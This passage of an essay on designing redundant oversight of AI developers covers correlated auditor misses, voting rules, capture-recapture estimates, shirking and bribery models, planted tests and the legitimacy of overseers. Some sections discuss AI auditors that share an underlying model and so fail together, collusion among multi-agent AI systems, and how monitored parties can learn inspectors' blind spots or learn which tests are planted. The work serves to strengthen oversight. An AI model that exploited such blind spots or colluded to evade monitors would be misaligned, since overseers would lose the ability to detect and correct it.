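A body's own miss rate is therefore a poor guide to how much it adds to the system. A mediocre inspectorate with an unusual method could catch more of the problems that other bodies miss than an excellent one that repeats their checks.

In the example, even the hard violations have some chance of discovery. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) considers a worse possibility, in which an AI system and its AI auditors share a component, such as the same underlying model. The shared component can sometimes make all of them fail for the same reason. If that happens for 5% of faults, at least 5% will escape, however many auditors with that component are added. An auditor without the component could find some of those faults.

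Ghanem and Al-Bander also use a formula from survey sampling to calculate how many independent auditors a group is worth. If the correlation between the auditors' misses is ρ, then n auditors are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, no group is worth more than two, however large it is. In the example where all the bodies struggle with the same tenth of violations, the correlation is 0.64, so three bodies are worth about 1.3. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that auditors with no components in common may still miss the same hard cases, as the students' programs did.

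### False alarms and voting rules

Extra bodies also raise more false alarms. Suppose each of three bodies wrongly reports a violation in 5% of clean cases, and these errors are independent. If one alarm is enough to trigger action, an innocent developer avoids action only when all three bodies get the case right. The chance of this is 0.95³, or 85.7%, so the bodies act wrongly in 14.3% of clean cases.

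Requiring two of the three to agree reduces this to about 0.7%, but it raises the share of violations missed from 0.1% to 2.8% if the bodies' errors are independent. The table shows these rules and the strictest one, which requires all three bodies to report a violation before anybody acts. The column for shared weaknesses uses the same easy and hard violations as before.

| Rule for taking action | Misses, independent errors | Misses, shared weaknesses | False alarms, independent errors |
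|---|---|---|---|
| One body working alone | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Any one of three | 0.1% | 5.5% | 14.3% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 9.3% | 0.7% |
| All three | 27.1% | 15.2% | 0.01% |

These percentages can mislead if violations are rare. Suppose the bodies examine 1,000 new AI models, of which 20 break the rules. With independent errors, the any-one rule would almost always catch all 20, but would also produce about 140 false alarms. The two-of-three rule would usually catch 19 or 20 and produce about seven false alarms. Each additional violation caught by the any-one rule would come with about 246 more false alarms, which would be absurd if the violation were a form filed late but might be acceptable if it could shut down several countries' hospitals.

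The two-of-three rule helps little when all three bodies struggle with the same violations. Together they miss 9.3% of all violations, barely fewer than one body alone. On the hard tenth of violations, the rule makes detection worse. One body would miss 82% of these, but a majority of three misses 91%, because a body that detects one is usually outvoted.

Adding voters can make this worse. With five bodies and a majority rule, the overall miss rate rises from 9.3% to 9.6%. Eckhardt and Lee found the same effect in software. On any input where more than half of programmers would make a mistake, a larger group is more likely to produce a wrong majority. In one of their examples, seven versions of a program did better than any larger number. They show that majority voting is guaranteed to do at least as well on average as a single version if there is no input that more than half of programmers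 would get wrong, though it can also help when there are such inputs.

The false alarms may also have a common cause. If all three bodies use the same test and it wrongly flags a harmless model, the two-of-three rule does little to protect the model's developer.

Alternatively, disagreement can trigger a response milder than punishment. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs controlled the signals, and the lights turned red whenever the programs disagreed. A needless red light would delay a train, which is less harmful than the deaths a wrong green light could cause. The Airbus A310 had two programs controlling its slats and flaps, which are movable parts of the wing. If the programs disagreed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected, and the crew could land safely by other procedures.

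An oversight system could similarly respond to a single alarm by pausing a release and having another team examine the model. It would take stronger action only if that team confirmed the problem. This keeps the any-one rule's chance of noticing a violation while reducing the harm from false alarms. But the second team would need a different method, or it might repeat the original mistake. The arrangement also doesn't help when all the bodies make the same mistake, because they then have no disagreement to investigate.

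### The Challenger decision

Heimann used the distinction between misses and false alarms to study NASA before and after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Launching an unsafe shuttle is a miss, because the reviewers failed to recognise a danger, and holding back a safe one is a false alarm. Which error is more likely depends on whose approval a launch requires.

A serial structure requires every reviewer to approve the launch, while a parallel structure requires only one to approve it. Suppose again that three independent reviewers each wrongly approve 10% of unsafe launches and wrongly reject 5% of safe ones. In the serial structure, only 0.1% of unsafe launches go ahead, but NASA holds back 14.3% of safe ones. The parallel structure almost never holds back a safe launch, but lets 27.1% of unsafe ones go ahead.

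This explains why Landau's argument can seem to support opposite reforms. Someone who wants to prevent explosions will see a third compulsory approval as a backup, while someone who wants to get shuttles into orbit will see it as another thing that can go wrong. Advice to add redundancy is incomplete if it leaves out which error the extra reviewer should prevent.

The history of NASA that Landau and Chisholm tell fits this analysis. During the Apollo programme, a special unit outside the normal chain of command independently reviewed all critical decisions, including launches. NASA also carried out independent tests and developed alternative designs in parallel. For the shuttle, it cut parallel development, analysis and testing to save money. The evening before Challenger's last flight, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company responsible for the booster rockets, asked NASA to postpone the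 launch because they were worried about the O-rings, the seals whose failure destroyed the shuttle. Their warning never reached the NASA official who made the final decision.

A reviewer whose objection does not reach the decision-maker adds no protection. In the example, losing one of the three reviewers raises the proportion of unsafe launches that go ahead from 0.1% to 1%, and losing a second raises it to 10%. Wrongful delays also fall, from 14.3% to 9.8% and then to 5%. Managers notice that there are fewer delays almost immediately, but they may not notice the greater danger for years because most launches are safe anyway.

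This could be one reason organisations repeatedly weaken their own checks. *Repeated Failures in the Management of High Risk Technologies* (Heimann, 2005) examines the "cycles of failure" that can trap such organisations. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003.

The arithmetic does not show how much the structure of the decision contributed to the Challenger disaster. The reviewers were under the same pressure to keep to the launch schedule, so their errors were probably not independent, and another signature might have added little. NASA's more cautious methods had also failed before. In 1967 a fire on the ground killed three astronauts in an Apollo spacecraft. Landau and Chisholm attribute the fire to terrible negligence by the main contractor, but they think NASA responded better that time because its leaders admitted the error and quickly changed how they got information from the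 field.

### Estimating what everyone missed

Two oversight bodies can also use the overlap in their findings to estimate how many violations neither has found. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them and put them back, then see what proportion of a second catch is marked. If half the second catch is marked, the first catch probably contained about half the fish in the lake.

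Suppose that A finds 30 violations and B, searching separately, finds 24, of which 18 are also on A's list. A has therefore found 18 of B's 24, or 75%. If A found the same proportion of all violations, its 30 are 75% of the total, which must be 40:

30 × 24 / 18 = 40

Together, the two bodies have found 36 different violations, so an estimated four remain undetected. Neither body could have made this estimate from its own records alone. A parliamentary committee that received both lists could do the calculation in a minute, provided the lists described the violations clearly enough to match them across the two.

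With numbers this small, chance strongly affects the estimate. If the lists had 15 violations in common instead of 18, the estimate would be 48 in total and nine unseen. With 21 in common, it would be about 34 in total and one unseen.

Shared weaknesses are a more serious problem because they make the estimate too low. The violations on B's list are disproportionately easy ones, which A is also good at finding, so A's success rate on B's list overstates its success rate on violations in general.

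The earlier example shows how large this error can be. Suppose there are 1,000 violations, of which 900 are easy to find and 100 are hard, and each body again misses 2% of the easy ones and 82% of the hard ones. On average, each finds 900, with about 868 in common. The formula gives a total of about 934, and the two bodies have found about 932 between them. They would conclude that they had missed one or two violations, when they had actually missed about 68, nearly all of them hard.

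Collecting more cases makes the estimate more precise but does not correct this error. A low estimate is therefore poor evidence that two similar bodies have found nearly everything, but a high estimate is still a reason to worry. When two bodies have different weaknesses, the formula overestimates the number of unseen violations. If A and B each had trouble with a different tenth of the 1,000 violations, the formula would give about 12 unseen violations when the true number was about four.

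The way the bodies work together can also distort the estimate. If B starts from A's findings, their lists will overlap more, which lowers the estimate of unseen violations, while dividing the work to avoid duplication reduces the overlap and raises it. False alarms also inflate the estimate, since B is unlikely to list a violation that A reported by mistake. The method works best when B rechecks a random sample of cases without knowing what A found, and someone then verifies the findings on both lists.

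Another approach is to test the bodies on cases with known answers. Knight and Leveson could count shared failures because they compared every result with the output of a 28th program, which earlier researchers had run on several million cases. In two previous experiments, researchers had assumed that a result was right if two programs agreed on it, so they could not detect errors that both programs made.

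An oversight system has no complete list of right answers, but it could plant some violations and see which bodies found them. For example, a developer working with the parliamentary committee could submit a model with a dangerous ability that the committee already knew about. This would reveal a weakness that all three bodies shared. However, it would test only for the kinds of violation that the committee had thought to plant, and the violations that are hardest to detect may be ones nobody has thought of.

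### When behaviour changes

In these calculations, each body's ability to find violations stays the same regardless of what others do. Eckhardt and Lee assume that inputs to a program arrive at random from a distribution that does not change. This is reasonable for some software, but a company that wants to hide a violation can learn what the inspectors are bad at. If companies adapted until half of all violations were the hard kind, three similar bodies would miss 27.6% instead of 5.5%, even if none of them became less careful.

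The bodies may also react to one another, by leaving difficult work to the others or agreeing to hide what they find. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that those who control the auditors do not collude in ways outside the model. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) includes the agencies' strategic behaviour in its theory.

Some loss of effort would be tolerable. Under the any-one rule, three independent bodies would miss fewer violations than one body with a 10% miss rate as long as each missed less than 46%. Under the two-of-three rule, the limit is about 20%. These limits assume that the bodies neglect different cases. If each body leaves the same kind of violation to the other two, and that kind makes up a fifth of all violations, together they will miss at least 20%, twice the single body's rate.

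## Models of shirking and collusion among overseers

Inspectors choose how hard to look, and officials choose whether to report what they find. Game theory models such choices by assuming each player acts to get the best result for themselves, given what they expect the others to do.

### Leaving the work to others

In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described a game called the volunteer's dilemma, in which a whole group benefits if one member makes a sacrifice. Suppose a company has broken a rule, and any oversight body that inspects it will discover this. Each body values a caught violation at 4, whoever catches it, and loses 1 by inspecting. A body on its own gets 3 by inspecting and nothing otherwise, so it always inspects. When there are two, each would prefer the other to inspect, because it would then get 4 instead of 3.

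The bodies could agree that A will inspect and the others will rely on A. If they have no such agreement, the usual prediction is the symmetric equilibrium, in which every body inspects with the same probability and none could do better by changing its own. This requires inspecting and waiting to be equally attractive. Inspecting brings 3 for certain. Waiting brings 4 if at least one other body inspects, so the chance that none of the others inspects must be exactly 1/4. With n bodies:

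(chance that one body waits)^(n−1) = 1/4

chance that all n wait = (1/4)^(n/(n−1))

With three bodies, each waits half the time, and nobody inspects 12.5% of the time. Adding more bodies makes each one wait more often. The chance that all the others wait stays at 25% for any given body, but the chance that nobody inspects rises towards 25%.

Now suppose that parliament pays a reward of 4 to a body that finds a violation nobody else has found. This makes inspecting more attractive only when the others do nothing, and the 1/4 in both formulas falls to 1/8.

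| Number of bodies | Each body inspects, no reward | Nobody inspects, no reward | Nobody inspects, with the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 75% | 6% | 2% |
| 3 | 50% | 12.5% | 4% |
| 5 | 29% | 18% | 7% |

The reward cuts the risk by more than half, but the risk still grows with the number of bodies. A penalty works better in this game. If parliament fines a body 1.5 whenever another body finds a violation it missed, waiting brings at most 2.5, so every body inspects. Back-checks, which an experiment in Gujarat, India, used to judge auditors' accuracy, could supply the evidence for such fines. But real inspections sometimes fail, so the fine would also punish bodies that had looked carefully. As for the reward, unless somebody verifies the report, a body can collect it by inventing a violation.

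Experiments only partly support the model. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, had 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia play the game once, in groups of 3, 15, 39 or about 100. Everyone in a group received €10 if at least one member volunteered, and each volunteer paid €5 or €8. In groups of three, 67% had a volunteer at the lower cost and 41% at the higher cost. Every larger group had at least one volunteer, although the theory predicts that larger groups fail more often. In groups of 15 at the lower cost, 20% of people volunteered, about four times the predicted rate. Only one group of 39 and one of about 100 played at each cost. But Kopányi-Peuker describes another experiment, by Goeree and colleagues, in which groups of 2 to 12 played repeatedly. People volunteered less often in larger groups, yet those groups were more likely to have a volunteer.

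Some people may like to be the one who helps. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, let participants give up $1 or $4 to help a group member who had missed out on a bonus. Between 15% and 36% volunteered at the first possible moment, which suggests they wanted to help personally. When the cost was $1, this share rose from 22% to 36% if the experimenters publicly named the people who paid. Parliament could likewise name the body that found each violation. Still, giving up a dollar in a laboratory is much easier than assigning scarce experts to a company for six months.

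### When agencies have their own aims

Ting drops the volunteer's dilemma's assumption that all the bodies want the violation caught. In Ting's model, a political principal delegates a task and chooses how many agencies to assign to it. The agencies have their own policy preferences, which may oppose the principal's, and choose what policy to follow or how much effort to make.

Redundancy can help the principal when the agencies do not share the principal's goals. For example, suppose a parliament wants strict oversight of AI companies but cannot tell which agencies agree, and each agency independently has an even chance of agreeing. The chance that at least one agency wants strict oversight is 50% with one agency and 87.5% with three.

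Ting finds that redundancy helps less if even one agency has preferences close to the principal's, and that several agencies can then be less effective than one because each leaves work to the others. In the volunteer's dilemma, for example, a single committed body always inspects, but there is a 6% chance that neither of two equally committed bodies does. A government that already has one dedicated inspectorate could therefore weaken it by creating another with the same job.

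Redundancy can also be unnecessary if the principal can end an agency's authority over the task, since this gives the principal another way to control the agency. The law often protects democratic oversight bodies from losing their authority this way. Ting's result suggests that a second body is more useful where this protection is strong, because parliament needs another body to rely on if the first stops doing its job and cannot easily be closed.

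### Nuclear guards

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States quickly deployed more security forces at its nuclear facilities, and experts urged Congress to add guards and patrols. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make the facilities less secure. Guards might all fail for the same reason, or each might rely on the others to keep watch ("social shirking"). Managers who felt safer might also take more risks, which Sagan called "overcompensation".

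Overcompensation could cancel out an improvement in detection. In an earlier example, one body missed 10% of violations, and three bodies with the same weaknesses missed about 5.5%. Suppose companies trust the three bodies to catch anything serious and become careless, so that violations rise from 100 to 200 a year. The number of missed violations then rises from 10 to about 11.

Sagan was also concerned about insiders. A guard knows the site and can get past its defences, so each new guard is another person who might help a thief. Suppose an attacker succeeds if every guard misses the attack, or if any guard secretly helps. Each guard misses 30% of attacks and has a 1% chance of helping. If these chances are independent, the attacker succeeds 30.7% of the time against one guard and 4.7% against four. With ten guards, the success rate rises again to 9.6%, nearly all of it because of insiders.

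The best number in this example is four, but it would be six if only one guard in 1,000 were willing to help. Sagan's argument is therefore a reason to look for the right number of guards, as in the title of Bunn's (2004) commentary, *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*. The design writer Don Norman agreed with Sagan in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), adding that both experts and amateurs often weaken the systems they are trying to protect.

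Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated the effect of adding guards to a simple security system. The results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including shared failure. Because the simulation used Sagan's hypotheses to describe the guards' behaviour, it is useful evidence about what the mechanisms would do if they existed, but it cannot establish that real guards behave that way.

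The insider argument applies to leaks from oversight bodies, since each extra body with access to a dangerous AI model makes a leak more likely. It applies less to reporting, because a corrupt employee at body A usually could not stop B and C from reporting a violation, whereas a guard who opens a gate undermines all the other guards.

### Buying silence

Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) provides the basic economic model of collusion between an overseer and the overseen. Its three players are a principal, a supervisor and an agent. The supervisor may find evidence about the agent that the principal cannot see, and the agent may pay the supervisor to hide it. To prevent this, the principal has to make reporting worth more to the supervisor than the agent would pay for silence.

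Suppose hiding a violation is worth 6 to a company. An overseer who hides it has a 25% chance of losing 10, so the overseer will want at least 2.5 to stay silent. The company could pay 3, and both would gain. Bribing two overseers would cost at least 5, which is still worth paying, but bribing three would cost at least 7.5, which is more than the 6 the company would gain.

A principal with only one overseer could get the same protection by other means. Paying the overseer more than 3.5 for reporting the violation would raise the bribe needed for its silence above 6, as would raising the chance of exposure above 60%. In *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (1993), Kofman and Lawarrée consider a company with an internal auditor who may collude and an external auditor who is honest but expensive. The principal can send in the external auditor at random, so the internal auditor never knows which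 reports the external one will check.

The protection from having three overseers is fragile because it depends on the source of the 25% risk of exposure. If each overseer mainly fears exposure by the others, all three can agree to stay silent, risk almost nothing, and share the company's 6. If journalists or whistleblowers might still reveal the secret, the overseers would want payment for that risk. At these figures, buying all three stops being worthwhile once the outside risk exceeds 20%.

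The calculation also assumes that all three overseers have found the violation. If only A has found it, the company needs to bribe only A. Bodies with different methods are less likely to miss the same violations, but the violations that only one of them can find are the easiest to hide by bribery. Some duplication is therefore useful even if it doesn't help detect more violations, because the company then has to bribe more overseers.

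Uncertainty about what other regulators know can also limit collusion. In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999), Laffont and Martimort divide information about a company between two regulators. Because neither knows what the other has learned, each can gain less from a deal with the company. Laffont and Martimort find that this reason for separating regulators would disappear if regulators were reliably honest.

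All these safeguards may fail when the stakes are high. If hiding the violation were worth 60 to the company, it could bribe 23 overseers at 2.5 each and still profit. An advanced AI model may be worth billions of dollars to its developer, while an official who hides a report risks a career and perhaps years in prison. To match the stakes, the company itself would have to face penalties if exposed, such as fines that grow with the value of the product.

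*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) says that collusion is easier when the participants are few, deal with each other repeatedly, can see what the others do, and have a lot to gain, and when newcomers cannot easily join. Three permanent public bodies overseeing a handful of companies would fit this description well.

Idowu and colleagues collect remedies from human institutions, including rotating staff and offering leniency to the first participant who confesses. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of around €1.2 billion by revealing a cartel to the European Commission, which fined other truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016. A law could similarly protect the first oversight body or official to reveal a corrupt agreement, so that each participant would have to worry that another was about to confess.

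Transparency helps outsiders detect corruption, but companies in a cartel can also use published prices to check that the others are keeping to their agreement. Sealed bids make collusion harder to sustain than open auctions do, because a bidder can break the agreement before the others notice. Oversight bodies could similarly submit their reports to parliament on the same day, without first seeing one another's, and parliament could then publish them.

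A company may also threaten an overseer. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, analyse a game in which a principal relies on a monitor's reports and the person reported can retaliate. If the principal intervenes only after a report, every intervention reveals that the monitor made one. Acting on reports more consistently can therefore frighten the monitor into silence. A parliamentary committee could weaken such threats by ordering some investigations at random, so that an investigation would not prove that anybody had complained. Having three bodies would also help, because the company could not tell which one had reported it unless only one had access to the evidence.

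### Who watches the last watcher

Somebody has to pay the rewards, choose the random checks and punish corrupt overseers, and that person may also be lazy or corrupt. Besides voters, Hurwicz relied on people he called "intervenors", whose ethics rule out corruption and who have enough power or respect to discourage it in others. He thought such people existed, though they might be rare.

Even a few leaders who would expose any bribe could make a redundant system much harder to corrupt. Suppose one body in ten has such a leader. A company that needs to bribe one body runs a 10% risk of approaching one of these leaders, and a company that needs to bribe three runs a 27% risk. One honest body can be enough to ruin the conspiracy, which is the reverse of the insider problem, where a dishonest guard ruins a security system.

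Hurwicz also explained why good rules do not enforce themselves. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone, but the analysis may cover only the moves that the rules allow. Economists who conclude that such an arrangement needs no enforcement may have overlooked illegal moves. A guard with no better legal option than honest work may still gain by stealing. Designers of mutual monitoring therefore have to include bribes, threats and invented reports among the available moves.

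A circle of three guards is vulnerable to collusion. In *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, Strulovici (2021) objects that monitors in a circle have indirect control over their own monitors. Suppose B reviews A, A reviews C, and C reviews B. If A fears a harsh report from B, A can offer C a lenient review in exchange for a harsh review of B.

A chain that never loops back can also require ever larger rewards and fines. In Strulovici's model, one monitor investigates a possible criminal, a second checks whether the first made an unsupported accusation, a third checks the second, and so on. Any monitor who finds wrongdoing can offer to hide it for a payment. To prevent this, the reward for exposing a false accuser must be at least as large as the fine the accuser would otherwise pay. But a large reward tempts the monitor to invent an accusation, and deterring that requires a still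 larger fine, since investigations do not always uncover the lie.

The rewards needed to keep monitors honest grow quickly along the chain. Suppose a false accuser has a 50% chance of punishment. If an accusation earns a reward of 1, the fine must be at least 2 to deter false ones. The next monitor then needs a reward of at least 2 for exposing the accuser, which requires a fine of at least 4, and so on. After ten steps, the reward must be at least 1,024. Strulovici proves that if investigations can fail, monitors have no ethical motives and neighbours in the chain can make deals, truthful investigation is impossible unless the rewards can grow without limit.

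This result does not apply to Hurwicz's chain, which ends with voters or honest officials. But given the proof, it is risky to treat another layer of supervision as a substitute for either. Strulovici also notes that using two or more monitors at each level might make collusion harder, although they would need a way to settle disagreements.

When three oversight bodies review one another in a circle, each must be able to see the evidence behind the reports it reviews, and must lose something if it approves bad work. Assigning back-checks at random would make it harder to trade a lenient review now for one later. But with only three bodies, each has just two possible reviewers, so a reviewer's identity will be easy to guess. Someone outside the circle must also receive the reviews directly and be able to punish a body without the consent of the other two.

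### Testing the monitor

*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2012) offers a way to make a monitor do the work even when nobody else can see whether it has. In an example from Rahman's 2010 draft, Ann owns a restaurant and pays Bob to compare the money in the till with the night's bills. A fixed wage would let Bob skip the work, and a bonus for reporting a mismatch would encourage him to report one every night without looking.

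To make sure Bob counts the money, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. She pays him on those nights only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. He has to count the money to know which report will earn his wage.

A parliamentary committee could use the same idea to pay an inspector. Suppose it plants a violation in 1% of cases, and a careful inspection costs the inspector 1. The committee pays 100 for finding a planted violation and about 1.01 for correctly passing a clean case. An inspector who looks earns 2 on average, or 1 after the cost of inspecting. An inspector who doesn't look also averages 1, whether by always reporting a clean case or always reporting a violation. Looking therefore pays the same as guessing, and raising both rewards slightly makes it pay more.

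Such tests already exist. According to Rahman, the US Transportation Security Administration projects images of bombs onto airport screeners' monitors, and GAO investigators have smuggled nuclear material across the US border to test patrols. Rahman also says the monitor should not give the secret instructions, because the contract works only if the monitor has to discover them. An oversight body therefore should not plant its own tests.

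Public agencies may be unable to afford the scheme when tests are rare, because rarer tests require larger payments, as the reward of 100 in the example shows. The scheme also fails if someone tells the inspector which violations are planted, a risk that Rahman acknowledges. Asking an AI company to help with a test could increase this risk, since the company could earn goodwill by warning the inspector.

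A more basic difficulty is that Ann's contract assumes nobody else takes money from the till. If a waiter steals some on a night when Ann has taken nothing, Bob loses his wage by reporting the truth. Inspectors of real companies will find violations that nobody planted. Planted cases can test whether inspectors are looking, but the committee would also need another trusted overseer to confirm the real violations, and it would have to pay inspectors for reporting them too.

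If parliament published all the test results, the public could judge each body, but inspectors might have less incentive to do their work well. *Monitor Reputation and Transparency* (Marinovic and Szydlowski, 2023) models a regulator who decides what to disclose about a monitor who cares about its reputation. The monitor's incentives are strongest when its reputation is neither very good nor very bad, and verifiable disclosure destroys these incentives. Random delays or less precise information can work better. Citizens also have other reasons to want test results, including deciding whether to replace their leaders. Publishing combined results after a delay might both motivate inspectors and inform citizens reasonably well.

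### Rival agencies

Rivalry makes collusion less attractive, since a body that wants another's budget or prestige gains by exposing its mistakes. Farber and O'Connell (2017), in *Agencies as Adversaries*, argue that conflict between US government agencies can be useful and that governments should not always try to remove it. Government Executive's *When Interagency Conflict Is a Good Thing* summarises the three kinds of relationship that they describe:

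- **Hierarchical conflict** occurs when one agency can overrule another. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, for example, can reject proposed regulations on cost-benefit grounds.
- **Advisory or monitoring conflict** occurs when one agency decides and another can comment. In 2016 the Environmental Protection Agency disputed another agency's environmental review of a pipeline, and a White House council intervened.
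- **Conflict between equals** occurs when agencies have similar power over the same ground, as the Food and Drug Administration and the Department of Agriculture do in food safety.

Agencies may have different expertise, information and political supporters, so their disputes can reveal something that each would have missed alone. Farber and O'Connell also think that monitoring by another agency can prevent groupthink, and that interest groups find it harder to capture a policy area when power is shared between equals. Equal power often brings in more participants but reduces accountability, which is a serious problem for a system that has to answer to voters. It is less clear who is responsible for a decision than in a hierarchy, and each agency can blame the other.

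Rival overseers can also make demands that cannot all be met. Government Executive describes a dispute in the early 1980s in which the workplace safety agency told chocolate makers to install sound baffling around noisy machinery, while the Food and Drug Administration insisted on stainless steel machinery to keep the chocolate clean. A White House office eventually had to settle the conflict. Freeman and Rossi, whose work is reviewed on Jotwell, treat overlapping powers mainly as a coordination problem.

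Oversight bodies can use the same channels to coordinate and to collude. The Food and Drug Administration has over 100 agreements with other bodies, mostly federal agencies, on matters such as sharing information and dividing enforcement work. Such agreements can spare companies contradictory orders, but regular contact also makes it easier for the bodies to exchange favours. They could reduce this danger by coordinating the rules that companies must follow while keeping their investigations separate until each has reported. Requiring them to agree on every finding would remove much of the benefit of having rival bodies.

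### Choosing the numbers

The modeller chooses the payoffs in all these examples, and modest changes can reverse the advice. If the secret in the bribery example were worth 8 to the company instead of 6, bribing three overseers would be profitable. In the volunteer's dilemma with three bodies, the chance that nobody inspects is 35% if an inspection costs 2, but only 0.4% if it costs 0.1. Nobody has measured how much an inspectorate values catching a dangerous AI model, and doing so would be difficult because its director, inspectors and funders probably value it differently.

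The models also rest on assumptions about what overseers can do. In Diekmann's model, bodies either inspect or wait, but a real inspectorate can send a junior employee for an afternoon and record the visit as an inspection. Real overseers also talk to each other, remember past favours and worry about what their colleagues think of them. A model can include any of this, but only if the modeller thinks of it, and successful collusion leaves few records that would show what the model left out.

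## What makes an independent overseer legitimate

Whoever wins office can capture an oversight body that voters easily control through the government they elect, but if voters cannot control the body, its staff use public power without a mandate. For example, if the body wrongly blocked a useful medical model for two years and nobody could dismiss its director, patients could not use their votes to hold anyone responsible.

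### Friedrich and Finer

Two political scientists argued over a version of this problem in 1940 and 1941. Carl Friedrich, in *Public Policy and the Nature of Administrative Responsibility* (1940), thought parliaments could no longer supervise officials closely, because government had become too technical and officials set much of its policy while carrying it out. In his view, a responsible official responds to technical knowledge and to popular feeling. Other experts can tell when an official has ignored this knowledge, even if no member of parliament can.

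Herman Finer replied in *Administrative Responsibility in Democratic Government* (1941) that a sense of duty, however sincere, was not enough. Officials had to answer to somebody outside their ranks who could correct and punish them. He wanted elected representatives to direct officials "to the most minute degree that is technically feasible", because he thought they would otherwise abuse their power sooner or later.

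Each man identified a real weakness in the other's position. If no member of a parliament can recognise a bad test, the parliament cannot correct an AI inspectorate that uses one. Experts could recognise it, but they may have designed the test themselves or hope to work for the company that did.

Oversight bodies are a hard case for Finer because they often investigate the people who would be giving them orders. It is normal for a finance minister to direct tax inspectors, but alarming for the same minister to direct the ministry's own auditors. One compromise is for parliament to decide in advance what the body may investigate, what powers it has and how much it can spend, while the body decides which cases to open and what to conclude. These roles can still overlap, since parliament can stop an investigation by cutting its budget.

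### Answering to several audiences

Most public bodies answer to ministers, parliaments, courts, auditors and the press at once. Schillemans and Bovens (2011), in *The Challenge of Multiple Accountability*, ask whether so many lines of accountability protect the public or overload the body. In a 2005 study of ICANN, the organisation that manages internet domain names, the political scientist Jonathan Koppell took the pessimistic view. He used the term "multiple accountabilities disorder" for the problem of an organisation that tries to meet conflicting ideas of accountability and may end up satisfying nobody.

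Schillemans and Bovens weigh the burden of overlapping accountability against Landau's argument for redundancy. If one audience lacks the information, skill or interest to notice a problem, another can make up for it. They therefore treat the overlap as a possible strength too.

The burden of answering to several audiences depends partly on what they want. Suppose an inspectorate has 40 staff and answers to five audiences, each of which takes up two people's time, or a quarter of the staff in total. If all five accepted the same annual report, the work would take much less staff time, but they would also depend on the same account of the inspectorate's work, and none of them would learn about a missed problem that the report left out. It would be better for four audiences to share the report and the fifth to commission back-checks.

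Conflicting orders to an inspectorate are worse than repeated questions. If a minister wants quicker decisions and a citizens' panel wants stricter ones, the inspectorate can use either demand as an excuse for ignoring the other. Many groups can safely question it and publish criticism, but only one of them should be able to give it binding instructions on any one matter.

### Ways of giving the public control

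The public can control an overseer in several ways, each of which protects against a different threat.

| Method | Threat it meets | Threat it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Election | An overseer who ignores the public | Donors, party loyalty and voters who know little about the work |
| Appointment by parliament for a fixed term | Dismissal by a minister who dislikes a finding | A majority that appoints an ally, who then stays for the full term |
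| Appointment by several branches of government | Capture by one officeholder | Deals among the appointers, or empty seats when they disagree |
| Citizens chosen by lot | Career ambitions and influence bought in advance | Dependence on whoever chooses the experts and frames the questions |
| Open reports and a right of complaint | Concealment, and problems that insiders ignore | Secret evidence, violations no outsider notices, and reports that nobody acts on |

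Elections can influence individual decisions as well as the general direction of an office. Huber and Gordon (2004), in *Accountability and Coercion*, studied more than 22,000 sentences given by trial judges in Pennsylvania, who must periodically win a vote to stay in office. The judges became harsher as these elections approached, and Huber and Gordon attributed at least 1,800 additional years of imprisonment to this effect. An elected AI inspector might similarly become stricter just after a well-publicised accident, or more lenient in a district where an AI company employs many people.

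Voters may also pay little attention to elections for overseers. When England and Wales first elected police and crime commissioners, who oversee local police forces, in 2012, only about 15% of the electorate voted. When turnout is that low, a small organised group, such as a party or employees of the industry being overseen, can have a large influence.

The 15 judges of Italy's Constitutional Court serve single nine-year terms. The president, parliament and the country's highest courts each choose five of them, so none can fill a majority of the seats. But parliament took from November 2023 to February 2025 to replace one judge, and by then further departures had left the court with 11 members, the minimum it needs to sit. An oversight body that divides appointments this way needs a rule for vacancies, such as letting members stay until their successors arrive.

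Public reports help only if the overseer controls their content. In 2004 the United States Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to examine how counterterrorism programmes affect people's rights, and placed it inside the president's executive office. The White House made more than 200 changes to the board's first annual report, according to a newspaper account cited by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). One change deleted a passage about antiterrorism programmes that intelligence officials considered potentially problematic. A board member, Lanny Davis, resigned over the edits.

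Congress responded in 2007 by moving the board out of the president's office, giving its members six-year terms and allowing no more than three of the five to come from one party. The board also had to publish its reports as fully as the protection of classified information allowed. It still could not issue subpoenas (legal orders to produce evidence). It had to ask the attorney general, a member of the president's cabinet, to issue them.

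### South Africa's Chapter 9 institutions

Chapter 9 of South Africa's 1996 constitution created several independent bodies to "strengthen constitutional democracy". They include the Auditor-General, the Electoral Commission, the Human Rights Commission and the Public Protector, who investigates misconduct in government. The bodies are subject only to the constitution and the law, but they must report to the National Assembly, the elected lower house, at least once a year.

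The Public Protector serves a single seven-year term, and so has less reason to please the people who could otherwise grant a second one. The president appoints the Public Protector, but only on the recommendation of an all-party committee and at least 60% of the Assembly's members. The Assembly can remove a Public Protector only by a two-thirds vote, after a committee finds misconduct, incapacity or incompetence.

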